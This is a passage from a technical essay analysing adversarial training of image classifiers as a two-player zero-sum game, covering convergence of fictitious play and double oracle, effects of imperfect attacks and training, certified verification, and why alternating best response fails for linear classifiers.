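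Their main example, by contrast, takes many iterations. Two players each name a whole number below $n$. The larger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. At equilibrium both players name $n-1$. But if the largest number on either list is $M$, the best response is at most $M+1$, since anything larger cannot win 2 points. Starting from random numbers, the double oracle algorithm therefore takes a number of iterations proportional to $n$.

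The same argument applies to fictitious play. Until someone has named $n-1$, each player could gain at least 1 point per round by naming $M+1$, so the duality gap is at least 2. With $n=2^k$, the rules of the game can still be described in length proportional to $k$. This game usually has a unique best response, unlike the uphill search, so better tie-breaking would not help.

Real games may have more structure than these examples. In *The Hidden Game Problem*, Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025) consider games in which each player has a small unknown set of $r$ good actions, each of which beats every action outside the set whatever the opponent does. They are motivated by language, where only a tiny fraction of possible strings are grammatical and relevant. Their algorithm's running time per round does not depend on $N$, but it needs an oracle that can also handle random noise in the payoffs.

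Fictitious play would also benefit from this structure. A best response always belongs to the good set, so after the first round the players use only good actions, and the exponent in Robinson's bound depends on the sizes of the good sets instead of on $N$. Assuming a small good set seems a reasonable approximation for prompts. It is less convincing for image perturbations, because a perturbation that fools one network may do nothing to another, so no small set is likely to beat all the rest against every network.

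### The length of an arms race

Assos and colleagues use a weaker condition, which rules out only long sequences like the one in the number game. They call the relevant quantity the fat-threshold dimension. For a margin $\varepsilon$, it is the largest $m$ for which there are classifiers $f_1,\dots,f_m$, attacks $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_m$ and a threshold $\theta$ such that

$$L(f_i,\delta_j)\ge\theta+\varepsilon\ \text{ if } i\le j,\qquad L(f_i,\delta_j)\le\theta\ \text{ if } i>j .$$

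With $m=3$ the pattern looks like this:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | high loss | high loss | high loss |
| Classifier 2 | low loss | high loss | high loss |
| Classifier 3 | low loss | low loss | high loss |

This is an arms race in which each new classifier withstands all the earlier attacks and each new attack defeats all the classifiers so far. The dimension is the length of the longest such race in which the difference between high and low loss stays at least $\varepsilon$. It is about $n$ in the number game and about the number of different heights in the uphill search.

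The algorithm is a variant of double oracle in which the players take turns:

1. The defender searches all networks for a good mixture against the attacker's current list, and adds the networks in that mixture to the defender's list.
2. The attacker searches all perturbations for a good mixture against the defender's enlarged list, and adds those perturbations to the attacker's list.
3. The players stop as soon as one of them fails to improve the value of the game between the two lists by more than $\varepsilon$.

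Each search involves one finite list, so the players can use the one-sided method above, with multiplicative weights on the finite list and best responses, which need only be accurate to within $\varepsilon$, on the other side. If the players never stopped, their mixtures would form an endless arms race. Assos and colleagues show that this cannot happen if the dimension of the original game and a related measure $I$ of the complexity of the payoffs are both finite at every margin.

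The dimension is finite whenever the loss is continuous and the action sets are compact. The perturbation set can then be divided into finitely many cells so small that no classifier's loss varies by $\varepsilon$ within a cell. An arms race longer than the number of cells would have two attacks in the same cell, $\delta_j$ and a later one $\delta_k$. Classifier $f_k$ would have a loss of at most $\theta$ on $\delta_j$ and at least $\theta+\varepsilon$ on $\delta_k$, which is impossible because its loss varies by less than $\varepsilon$ within the cell. The algorithm therefore works under the same conditions as Danskin's theorem, and it also has a bound on the number of best responses.

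That bound is enormous. If $m$ is the dimension at a constant fraction of the margin $\varepsilon$, the number of calls to the oracle is at most of order

$$(1/\varepsilon)^{\,C I^2 m/\varepsilon^5},$$

where $C$ is a constant. Even if $C$, $I$ and $m$ were all 1, the bound for $\varepsilon=0.1$ would be $10^{100{,}000}$. The counting argument with cells also allows $m$ itself to be as large as the number of grid points. Assos and colleagues point out that some exponential dependence is unavoidable because of Hazan and Koren's lower bound, but that their algorithm often stops much earlier.

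### Dimensions of neural networks

A useful guarantee would need a much smaller dimension for neural networks than for arbitrary continuous functions. Most of the relevant results are about online learning, in which an adversary presents inputs one at a time and a learner predicts each label before seeing it. The Littlestone dimension of a class of functions is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when some function in the class labels every input correctly. A finite Littlestone dimension also rules out endless arms races measured by the error rate.

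In a game, we can treat classifiers as functions of attacks or attacks as functions of classifiers, and the two views can have very different Littlestone dimensions. *Littlestone Dimension and Its Dual* (2026) gives the example of all yes-no functions on $2^d$ points, which have dimension $2^d$ in one view and $d$ in the other. It also proves that the gap is at most exponential. A bound on the dimension of networks as functions of images therefore also bounds the dimension of the attacker's side, but the second bound may be much larger.

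Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel (2025), in *Online Learning of Neural Networks*, bound the number of mistakes for networks whose neurons output only +1 or −1. Even a single neuron with one input allows endless mistakes if inputs can come arbitrarily close to the point where its output changes. They therefore assume that every input stays at least a distance $\gamma$ from the boundary of every neuron in the first layer. Some networks with $d$ inputs still force a number of mistakes exponential in $d$. With further assumptions, the dependence on $d$ disappears:

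- If the output depends on only $k$ directions in the input space, the number of mistakes is at most about $(1.5/\gamma)^{k+2}$. With $\gamma=0.1$ and $k=3$, this is about 760,000.
- If the neurons in all $L$ layers keep the margin $\gamma$, it is at most about $\log Y/\gamma^{4L+2}$, where $Y$ is the number of classes. With $\gamma=0.1$, three layers and ten classes, this is about $2\times10^{14}$.

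The margin assumption fits adversarial training poorly because it would have to hold for perturbed images, and an attacker can move an image arbitrarily close to a neuron's boundary.

An older result by Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari, which Daniely and colleagues restate, needs no margin because it uses a continuous loss. It applies to networks with smooth enough activations in which the absolute weights entering each neuron sum to at most $B$. The total regret after $T$ rounds is then at most about $K\sqrt{T\log d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixels and $K$ grows exponentially with the depth of the network if $B$ is large. The bound depends on $d$ only through the logarithm.

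One can combine this with Assos and colleagues' other bound, which is $e^{Cs/\varepsilon^2}$. Here $s$ is a version of the Littlestone dimension for real-valued functions with margin $\varepsilon$. An adversary can force a regret of about $\varepsilon\sqrt{sT}$, so the regret bound implies that $s$ is at most about $K^2\log d/\varepsilon^2$. Ignoring further logarithms, the number of best responses is then at most

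$$e^{CK^2\log d/\varepsilon^4}=d^{\,CK^2/\varepsilon^4}.$$

For fixed $K$ and $\varepsilon$, this bound is polynomial in the number of pixels, so high dimension alone doesn't make the problem exponentially hard for such networks. But the exponent is so large that the bound has no practical value. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $C=K=1$, the bound is about $10^{34{,}900}$, far more than the number of digital perturbations. In a deep network, $K$ can also be many orders of magnitude above 1.

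### Adding noise to the best response

Follow the perturbed leader, which is fictitious play with random noise in each choice, has much better guarantees in high dimensions. An attacker who uses it chooses

$$\delta_t\in\arg\max_{\delta\in S}\Big[\sum_{i<t}L(f_i,\delta)+\sigma_t\cdot\delta\Big],$$

where $f_i$ are the past classifiers and $\sigma_t$ is a fresh random vector with one entry per pixel. The extra term pushes the perturbation in a random direction. Agarwal, Gonen and Hazan (2018), in *Learning in Non-convex Games with an Optimization Oracle*, proved that the number of rounds needed for low regret is polynomial in the dimension and in $1/\varepsilon$, even if the loss is not convex.

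This is consistent with Hazan and Koren's result because the oracle now solves a harder problem. In the uphill game, many corners beat everything on the list, and the original oracle could return a nearby one. With a small linear term added, it has to return the winning corner that lies furthest in a random direction, which it cannot find by checking neighbours. Agarwal and colleagues argue that adding a linear term should not make a non-convex problem harder in general. That is plausible for PGD, where the term only adds a constant vector to the gradient.

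The noise helps by making the attacker's choices more stable. With only one pixel, a larger $\sigma$ moves the best perturbation to the right. A new classifier can move it to the left, but an increase in $\sigma$ outweighs this shift if it is larger than any change the classifier can make to the slope of the total loss. The noise varies over a much wider range than that, so one more classifier changes the distribution of the attacker's choice only slightly. A player whose choices are this stable does almost as well as one who could include the current opponent in the record before choosing.

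Suggala and Netrapalli (2019), in *Online Non-Convex Learning*, improved the average regret to order $d^{3/2}/\sqrt T$, which is the best possible rate in $T$. They also proved that no deterministic method can guarantee vanishing regret for non-convex losses. Fictitious play can still converge without noise because the opponent also uses fictitious play.

For a universal perturbation with $d=3072$, reaching a regret of $\varepsilon=0.1$ takes about $d^3/\varepsilon^2\approx3\times10^{12}$ rounds, ignoring constant factors, if changing one pixel can change the loss by up to 1. If no single pixel can change the loss by more than $1/d$, the estimate falls to about $d/\varepsilon^2$, or 300,000 rounds. An attacker who perturbs each image separately can run the method for each image, and the average regret obeys the same bound. A defender who can respond optimally to the attacker's current distribution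 needs no noise, so the bound does not depend on the number of network weights.

The oracle calls within each round can run in parallel. In *Follow the Perturbed Leader*, Suggala and Netrapalli (2020) let both players draw many noise vectors at once and guess that the opponent will play much as before. For smooth losses, $T$ oracle calls then give a gap of order $1/\sqrt T$ in only about $\sqrt T$ rounds. However, the dependence on the dimension $d$ is worse, with a factor of $d^2$ in the number of rounds.

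These polynomial bounds count each best response as one step, although finding even one may be intractable for a deep network. The method tolerates some error in the best response, but the limit on that error applies to the loss summed over all past classifiers. To keep the average regret near 0.1 after a million rounds, the attacker would have to find a perturbation whose average loss over those classifiers is within about one ten-millionth of the maximum.

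## Imperfect attacks and imperfect training as best responses

Fictitious play requires an exact best response from each player in every round, and for a neural network even one is hard to find. Suppose the attacker uses universal perturbations, and let $L(f,\delta)$ be the average loss of classifier $f$ on the training images with $\delta$ added. After $t$ rounds, the attacker and the defender have to solve

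$$\max_{\delta\in S}\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^t L(f_k,\delta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{f}\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^t L(f,\delta_k).$$

Both players need a global optimum, but PGD and gradient descent move in small steps and can stop at a local optimum.

The record also grows every round. A PGD attack on the full record computes a gradient through every past classifier at each of its 40 steps. Over 100 rounds, this takes 198,000 gradients per image, compared with 3,960 for an attacker who responds only to the latest classifier. By round 100, the defender has to fit almost five million perturbed versions of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Both players can reduce computation by sampling from the record, but then they respond to an estimate of the opponent's average, which adds another error.

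### How hard the attacker's problem is

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A ReLU unit leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, note that this hardness applies to deciding whether any perturbation within a pixel bound changes a network's answer. Finding the highest loss is at least as hard. With two classes, the cross-entropy exceeds $\log 2$ exactly when the network prefers the wrong class, so an attacker who could always find the highest loss would know whether any perturbation causes a misclassification.

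Each ReLU is in one of two states, and once we fix all the states, the network is linear and the problem is easy. But a network with 300 ReLUs has $2^{300}$ combinations of states, or about $2\times10^{90}$. The Reluplex algorithm avoids most of them by considering the two states of a ReLU separately only when it has to. Katz and colleagues used it to prove properties of prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance that had 300 ReLUs each. If the payoff is linear in the networks' outputs, ten past classifiers of this size amount to one network with 3,000 ReLUs and about $10^{903}$ combinations.

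Current verifiers can handle much larger networks, usually for one image at a time. They compute bounds on the output over a region of inputs and, when the bounds are too loose, split the problem into cases. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven such tools, and α,β-CROWN came first. In a robustness case, a tool has to prove that a network's classification of one image stays the same under every perturbation up to a given size, or find a counterexample. The competition capped the total time limit for each benchmark at six hours, which allows 3.6 minutes each for 100 images. At that pace, checking the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 once could take up to 125 days on one machine.

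Much of this work also uses small perturbations. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) compares methods for training verifiable ReLU networks, using pixel shifts of up to 2 on CIFAR-10 and 1 on TinyImageNet, on the 0-to-255 scale. Mądry and colleagues allowed shifts of up to 8 on CIFAR-10.

Another way to get a proof is smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and checks that the most common answer wins by a wide margin. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) uses such a method and reports a certified accuracy of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 0.75, and 32.7% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5. Accuracy on unperturbed images is 85.4% and 72.3%, respectively. For roughly 40% of the images in each dataset, then, the classifier is right on the original but is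 not proven to stay right under attack.

The defender can sometimes confirm a good response without a verifier. Cross-entropy is never negative, so a network with a loss of 0.02 on all the recorded attacks is within 0.02 of the minimum. But if training stalls at 0.4, nobody can tell whether the recorded attacks make a lower loss impossible or the optimiser has failed to find one.

### Errors that shrink to zero

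Fictitious play still converges if the players' errors vanish over time. To speed up convergence, Van der Genugten (2000), in *A Weakened Form of Fictitious Play in Two-Person Zero-Sum Games*, let the players use any $\varepsilon_t$-best response in round $t$, with $\varepsilon_t$ tending to zero. Leslie (2010), in *Generalised weakened fictitious play and random belief learning*, notes that the speed-up holds for "a very specific choice" of errors.

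Leslie and Collins (2004), in *Generalised weakened fictitious play*, removed most of the restrictions. Let $\sigma_t$ be the pair of records after $t$ rounds and $b_t$ a pair of $\varepsilon_t$-best responses to them. The process is

$$\sigma_{t+1}=(1-\alpha_{t+1})\,\sigma_t+\alpha_{t+1}\,(b_t+M_{t+1}),$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the step size and $M_t$ a disturbance, such as the noise from drawing an action at random. In every finite two-player zero-sum game, the records converge to the set of equilibria if

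- the errors $\varepsilon_t$ tend to zero, at any speed,
- the step sizes $\alpha_t$ tend to zero but have an infinite sum, and
- late in play, the disturbances nearly cancel out over any stretch whose step sizes have a bounded sum.

*Robustness Properties in Fictitious-Play-Type Algorithms* (Swenson, Kar and colleagues, 2016) proves a similar result for players who respond to other summaries of the history, again without requiring the errors to shrink at a minimum rate. Danskin's 1981 version of the theorem for continuous games also allows some inaccuracy.

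Step sizes of $1/\sqrt t$ also qualify, and they give more weight to recent actions than steps of $1/t$ do. This weighting might suit adversarial training, where the early classifiers are poor and the attacker gains little by continuing to attack them. The guarantee then applies to a defender who picks a past classifier at random using the same unequal weights.

The proof compares the records with a path in continuous time that satisfies

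$$\frac{d\sigma}{ds}\in b(\sigma)-\sigma .$$

This is a differential inclusion, an equation in which the velocity may be any member of a set. Here the set contains more than one velocity whenever a player has several best responses. Each round advances the time $s$ by its step size, so with steps of $1/t$, round $t$ takes place at about $s = \log t$. *Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin, 2005) developed the general theory of processes that follow such an inclusion with vanishing errors. Late in play, the process stays close to exact solutions over any fixed length of time.

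In a zero-sum game, the duality gap shrinks like $e^{-s}$ along an exact solution. Over a time of 5, which takes the players from round $t$ to about round $148t$, the gap would fall to less than 1% of its starting value. The players' errors add to the gap, but the amount they add tends to zero as play goes on, and so does the gap.

Leslie and Collins state that the $\varepsilon$-best responses approach the exact ones uniformly as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, but this is not quite true near a tie. In matching pennies, if the column player has played heads 50.1% of the time, the row player's exact best response is heads, and tails is almost as good even though it is the opposite action. The theorem still holds because tails is an exact best response to a nearby record, such as 49.9% heads. The definition in Benaïm and colleagues (2005) allows a velocity that belongs to a nearby state, and Swenson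 and colleagues show that $\varepsilon$-best responses fit this definition.

The theorem would apply only if the errors in the attack and the training went to zero as the game went on. There is no reason to expect this of PGD with a fixed number of steps. A developer could add steps and random restarts in every round, but could not tell without a verifier whether the error was going to zero.

### Errors that last

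A more realistic assumption is that the errors stay below some fixed $\varepsilon$. The final duality gap can then exceed a few times $\varepsilon$, even in matching pennies.

Suppose each player keeps showing the same side of the coin until that side earns over $\varepsilon$ less than the other would against the opponent's record. Every choice is then an $\varepsilon$-best response. Let $u$ be the row player's share of heads minus the share of tails, and let $v$ be the same difference for the column player. The duality gap is $|u|+|v|$. The row player wants to match, so heads earns $v$ and tails earns $-v$. A row player showing heads therefore switches only when $v$ falls below $-h$, where $h=\varepsilon/2$. Likewise, after $u$ changes sign, the column player waits until $|u|$ exceeds $h$ before switching.

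Late in the game, play settles into a cycle. Consider the moment when $u$ has risen to $h$ and the column player finally switches to tails, and let $V$ be the value of $v$ at that moment. The row player is still showing heads, so $(u,v)$ moves in a straight line towards $(1,-1)$ until $v$ reaches $-h$. By symmetry, $u$ has then risen to $V$. Both coordinates have covered the same fraction of the distance to their targets, so

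$$\frac{1-V}{1-h}=\frac{1-h}{1+V},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad V=\sqrt{2h-h^2}\approx\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

The gap therefore stays at about $\sqrt\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.02$, it keeps moving between 0.13 and 0.15, around seven times the error. Making the players a hundred times more accurate, with $\varepsilon=0.0002$, shrinks the gap only by a factor of ten, to about 0.014, which is seventy times the error.

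By the same calculation, play can converge slowly even when the errors vanish. If $\varepsilon_t=1/\log t$, the conditions of Leslie and Collins hold, but these players would still have a gap of at least 0.2 after a million rounds.

This kind of delay seems plausible in adversarial training. A trainer who starts each round from the previous network may stay near it for a while after a very different network has become slightly better. The problem comes from responses that earn nearly the optimal payoff but are very different strategies from the exact best response. *On the Convergence of Model Free Learning in Mean Field Games* (2019), which studies games with a continuum of players, similarly requires approximate responses to stay close to the exact ones for its bound to hold, even though the errors in payoff average out.

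Noise can be less harmful than delay. In a finite game with $n$ actions, a player who uses the logit response with noise $\eta$ falls short of the best payoff by at most $\eta\log n$, so the gap at the logit equilibrium is at most the sum of the two players' shortfalls.

Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin (2012), in *Perturbations of Set-Valued Dynamical Systems, with Applications to Game Theory*, proved that in continuous time, play eventually stays in a small neighbourhood of an attractor of the exact dynamics if the players' responses are close enough to exact best responses, or to best responses to nearby strategies. The errors need not vanish over time. In a zero-sum game, the attractor is the set of equilibria, so the players can get as close to equilibrium as they like by making the errors small enough, but the theorem gives no formula for how small.

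They also describe matching pennies with exact best responses but a constant step size $\varepsilon$, so that the weight on old actions shrinks at a fixed rate. Play ends up within a distance of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the equilibrium. The constant step makes the players overshoot, which has much the same effect as the delay above.

*Nash without Numbers* (2026) gives an explicit bound for fictitious play with a lasting error. After $T$ rounds, neither player can gain more than

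$$\frac{T+1}{2T}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

by deviating. The error enters only as $\varepsilon/2$, but the bound never falls below 1/2, which is weak for payoffs between 0 and 1. The argument makes no use of the fact that one player's gain is the other's loss.

Adapting Robinson's induction gives a bound that does go to zero with $\varepsilon$. After $t$ rounds, an $\varepsilon$-best response has a total within $\varepsilon t$ of the best. Call an action eligible in a block of rounds if its total comes within $\varepsilon t$ of the best at some point in the block. If every action is eligible in a block of length $t^*$, the unscaled gap at the end is at most $4at^*+2\varepsilon t$, where $a$ is again the largest payoff in absolute value. If some action is not eligible, the players are in effect playing a smaller game with the same tolerance. Short blocks keep $4at^*$ small, but they make the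 tolerance large relative to the length of the block. The best compromise at every level of the induction gives a final gap of at most order

$$a\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{a}\right)^{1/(m+n-2)}.$$

This is Robinson's rate with $\varepsilon/a$ in place of $1/t$. For a two-by-two game it gives $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and the example of the slow players shows that this exponent is the best possible for games of that size. For a ten-by-ten game with $a=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, it gives a bound of 0.77 before constants, which is nearly useless. The actual error in larger games may be much lower, just as fictitious play often converges faster than Robinson's rate.

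### Algorithms that tolerate lasting errors better

The double oracle algorithm does not have this problem in finite games. *Online Double Oracle* (2021) proves that it reaches an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium when the players have only $\varepsilon$-best responses. The algorithm stops when neither player's search finds an improvement. If each search is accurate to within $\varepsilon$, any improvement it missed is at most $\varepsilon$, so the duality gap is at most $2\varepsilon$. Fictitious play never solves the game between the recorded actions, and its errors can build up over many rounds.

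If the defender uses multiplicative weights to mix a fixed list of classifiers and the attacker finds an $\varepsilon$-best response to each mixture, the attacker's error adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the gap.

Measuring the error as a factor is sometimes more natural. Hellerstein, Lidbetter and Pirutinsky (2018), in *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games*, study games with positive payoffs in which the maximising player has $n$ actions and the minimising player may have exponentially many. An α-approximate oracle for the minimising player returns an action whose payoff is at most α times that of the best response. With such an oracle, they compute a strategy for the maximising player that guarantees a payoff of at least $V^*/\alpha$, and one for the minimising player that keeps the payoff to at most $\alpha V^*$, where $V^*$ is the value of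 the game.

In adversarial training, this covers an attacker with a short list of universal perturbations and a defender who searches over all networks. If training always achieves a loss within a factor of two of the lowest possible, both players can get strategies within a factor of two of optimal.

A similar result holds when the attacker has the approximate oracle and the defender mixes $n$ given classifiers. Suppose the attack always finds at least $1/\alpha$ of the maximum loss. If the defender uses multiplicative weights until the average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, then in the notation of the previous section

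$$\max_\delta L(\bar p,\delta)\;\le\;\frac{\alpha}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T L(p_t,\delta_t)\;\le\;\alpha\Big(\min_f L(f,\bar q)+\varepsilon\Big)\;\le\;\alpha\,(V^*+\varepsilon).$$

Hellerstein and colleagues prove their theorem for two algorithms, neither of which is fictitious play. The first uses the ellipsoid method, a linear programming technique that is too slow in practice, and the second uses multiplicative weights. The second takes on the order of $\alpha\,n\log n/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to come within a factor $\alpha(1+\varepsilon)$ of optimal for both players. An additive guarantee requires only about $\log n/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

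In one application, a searcher opens boxes to find a hidden object and must open some boxes before others. Finding the searcher's best response is NP-hard, but known algorithms come within a factor of two, so both players can get 2-optimal strategies. PGD on a deep network has no such guarantee. A small factor can also be very hard for the defender to achieve. If the lowest possible loss is 0.01 and training reaches 0.05, the additive error is only 0.04 but α is 5.

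### How errors distort the measured gap

Imperfect best responses also make it harder to tell how far play has converged. The upper term of the duality gap is the highest loss that any attack can inflict on the defender's mixture, and a weak attack finds a lower number. The lower term is the lowest loss that any classifier can achieve against the attacker's mixture, and imperfect training finds a higher number. Both errors make the gap look smaller:

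$$\text{reported gap}=\text{true gap}-\text{attacker's error}-\text{defender's error}.$$

For example:

| | True | Found | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest loss against the defender's mixture | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Lowest loss against the attacker's mixture | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Duality gap | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The reported bounds on the value are 0.38 and 0.45, but the value could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.60. A developer who stops when the reported gap falls below 0.1 would stop here, although the true gap is 0.30.

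If the attack had found only 0.35, the reported gap would be −0.03. A true gap is never negative, so such a result proves that at least one search has failed. A search can also fail when the reported gap is small and positive, but the gap alone doesn't reveal it.

Combining bounds from different rounds, though useful in Robinson's bracket, makes the problem worse because the developer would keep the lowest upper bound found so far. If the attack usually misses the maximum loss by 0.02 but misses it by 0.20 in one round, the faulty bound may well be the lowest and would then stay in use for the rest of the run. Trying several attacks on each mixture and keeping the highest loss helps, because every loss found is one that an attacker can inflict.

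### When weak attacks make a defence look strong

A defender who trains against a weak attack may end up with networks on which that attack fails. Suppose one network has a true worst-case loss of 0.50, of which the attack finds 0.48, and another has a true worst-case loss of 0.90, of which it finds only 0.20. The second network looks better under this attack. The attacker's error therefore depends on the defender's choice, and a small error on current networks doesn't guarantee a small error on later ones.

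This happened with several published defences. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven of them relied on missing or misleading gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. For example, rounding the pixel values before they enter the network makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so PGD does not move. An attacker who ignores the rounding when computing gradients may still find a successful perturbation. Melis and colleagues wrote in 2026 that adversarially trained networks often fall short against stronger or adaptive attacks.

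Adversarial training minimises the loss that an attack finds, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. It can therefore reduce its training loss by making the bound less accurate. Certified training minimises an upper bound, so a low training loss guarantees a low worst-case loss on the training images, but this method often reduces accuracy on unperturbed images.

A common upper bound comes from interval bound propagation, which computes the range of each unit from the ranges of the units that feed into it. The bound can be loose. If two units are always equal and range from 0 to 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. Training on tighter bounds usually produces worse networks, though, apparently because the objective is harder to optimise. The best recent methods combine an attack with interval bounds, so their training loss is not guaranteed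 to be an upper or lower bound, and a verifier has to check the finished network.

A developer could also bound the true duality gap by using an upper bound on the worst-case loss of the defender's mixture and subtracting a lower bound on the minimum loss against the attacker's mixture. The loss found in training is not a valid lower bound because the true minimum may be lower, but zero is valid since loss is never negative. If a verifier showed that no attack raises the mixture's loss above 0.70, the true gap would be at most 0.70.

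Verifying each network separately would not show the benefit of mixing them. In the earlier example with points at −1, 0 and +1, the worst-case error rate is 1 for each classifier but 3/4 for an equal mixture of the two. To prove the lower rate, a verifier has to find the worst perturbation for both classifiers together, and this problem grows with each classifier added to the mixture.

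## Order of play, averaging and what ordinary adversarial training computes

In ordinary adversarial training, the attacker perturbs a batch of images to fool the current network, and the trainer updates the network on those images. Neither player revisits earlier attacks or networks. If each played an exact best response, the procedure would be alternating best response, which Robinson's theorem does not cover.

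Taking turns does no harm in itself, since Robinson's proof also covers players who update in turn. The trouble is the missing memory. Suppose attack 1 fools only classifier 1 and attack 2 fools only classifier 2, and the attacks do different amounts of damage:

| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Attack 2 | 0 | 1 |

Under alternating best response, the attacker targets classifier 1, the defender switches to classifier 2, the attacker follows, and the cycle repeats forever. Saving all the classifiers and drawing one at random doesn't help. Each player uses each action half the time, so attack 1 causes an expected loss of 1 against the defender's mixture, while classifier 2 limits the expected loss from the attacker's mixture to 1/2. The duality gap stays at 1/2 however long they play. Fictitious play converges to the game's value, 2/3, with the defender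 using classifier 1 a third of the time.

### A linear classifier that keeps changing sign

Balcan and colleagues analyse alternating best response in a game between an attacker and a linear classifier, which predicts a label $y$ of +1 or −1 from the sign of $w^\top x$. Feature $x_i$ has mean $\mu_i$ in class +1 and $-\mu_i$ in class −1, and the features are independent given the label. The attacker may shift every feature of every input by up to $\varepsilon$, and the loss is

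$$\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\,1-y\,w^\top(x+\delta))\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the hinge loss, which is zero only if the classifier is right by a margin of at least 1. The second penalises large weights.

A feature is non-robust if $|\mu_i|\le\varepsilon$, which means the attacker can move its mean to zero or beyond. The best attack against weights $w$ is $\delta=-y\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which shifts all inputs of a class by the same vector.

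Take a non-robust feature with $\mu=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$. If its weight is positive, the attacker shifts its mean in class +1 from 0.01 to −0.01. The feature now predicts the wrong label, so a classifier trained on the perturbed data gives it a negative weight. The attacker then reverses the shift, and the mean becomes 0.03. The feature now predicts the label better than it did in the original data, so the next classifier gives it a positive weight again. A robust feature with a mean of 0.05 would still have a mean of 0.03 after the downward shift, so the shift would not cause the next classifier to give it a negative weight.

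The proof compares a weight of the wrong sign with a weight of zero. Setting the weight to zero lowers the penalty and, by Jensen's inequality, does not raise the hinge loss, because the feature is independent of the others. The new weight is therefore either zero or opposite in sign to the old one.

Changing signs do not rule out convergence, because the weights could shrink to zero. Balcan and colleagues exclude this for data with one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label with probability $p$ and its opposite otherwise. The weak features have positive means $\mu_j$ below $\varepsilon/2$ and standard deviations of at most $\sigma$, where $\sigma\ge1$. Let $m^2=\sum_j\mu_j^2$. If

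$$p<1-\frac12\left(\frac{\sigma}{m}+\frac{\lambda}{2m^2}\right)-\frac12\sqrt{\frac2\lambda}\,\sigma,$$

then the weak features carry at least a fixed share of the squared weight in every round. Each of their weights changes by at least its own size per round, so the weights could only converge to zero. A lower bound on $\lVert w\rVert$ rules that out too, and so they never converge.

This condition is hard to satisfy. With $p=0.7$ and $\sigma=1$, no number of weak features satisfies it unless $\lambda$ exceeds about 5.6. With $\lambda=10$ and weak means of 0.01, satisfying it takes about a million weak features.

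### The equilibrium that alternation misses

The same game has a pure equilibrium. The attacker shifts each robust feature by the full $\varepsilon$ towards the other class, but shifts each non-robust feature by its mean, which leaves it with mean zero in both classes. The defender's best response is to give the non-robust features no weight, and the attacker then gains nothing by shifting them differently. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has the same weights, with zero on all non-robust features.

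The equilibrium attack is weaker than the attacker's usual response, which overshoots and so creates a signal with the opposite sign. The attacker could also remove the signal by randomising. In the example, the mean in class +1 is −0.01 after a downward shift and 0.03 after an upward one, so using the downward shift three quarters of the time gives

$$\tfrac34(-0.01)+\tfrac14(0.03)=0 .$$

Fictitious play moves towards such a mixture because a defender who trains on all recorded attacks would exploit any remaining nonzero mean. Alternating best response uses the two shifts equally often, so the mean averages 0.01, as in the unperturbed data.

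Balcan and colleagues compare alternation with what they call optimal adversarial training. For a linear classifier one can put the formula for the best attack straight into the loss, which leaves an ordinary minimisation:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\,1-y\,w^\top x+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1)\big]+\frac\lambda2\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The extra term $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, is the most the attacker can subtract from the margin. They prove that this method also puts zero weight on non-robust features.

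In a synthetic experiment with $\varepsilon=0.02$, the strong feature matched the label 70% of the time, and 2,000 weak features had means of 0.01 and standard deviations of 0.01. Alternating training reached 100% accuracy on unperturbed data and 0% under attack, because the weak features together almost determine the label but the attacker can reverse them all. Optimal adversarial training reached 70% in both cases, and its weights were steadier from round to round. The experiment used $\lambda=0.01$, which is far too small for the non-convergence theorem to apply, so weights can evidently fluctuate in games that don't meet its conditions.

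The second experiment trained linear classifiers to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, using 8,000 MNIST images and five gradient steps per round. With a pixel bound of 64/255, accuracy under attack after ten rounds was around 80% for the optimal method and 20% for alternating training, whose weights changed almost three times as much per round. With a bound of 96/255, the accuracies were about 50% and 0%. Both methods scored 0% at 128/255, where the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

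### What small gradient steps change

An obvious objection is that nobody trains a network to a full best response after each attack. Mądry and colleagues take one gradient step and then compute a new attack. In the linear game, this removes the problem. For an input with positive hinge loss, the gradient with the attack held fixed is

$$-yx+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w),$$

apart from the penalty term, and the loss in optimal adversarial training has the same gradient wherever no weight is zero. So a fresh attack followed by one gradient step is a step of gradient descent on the worst-case loss.

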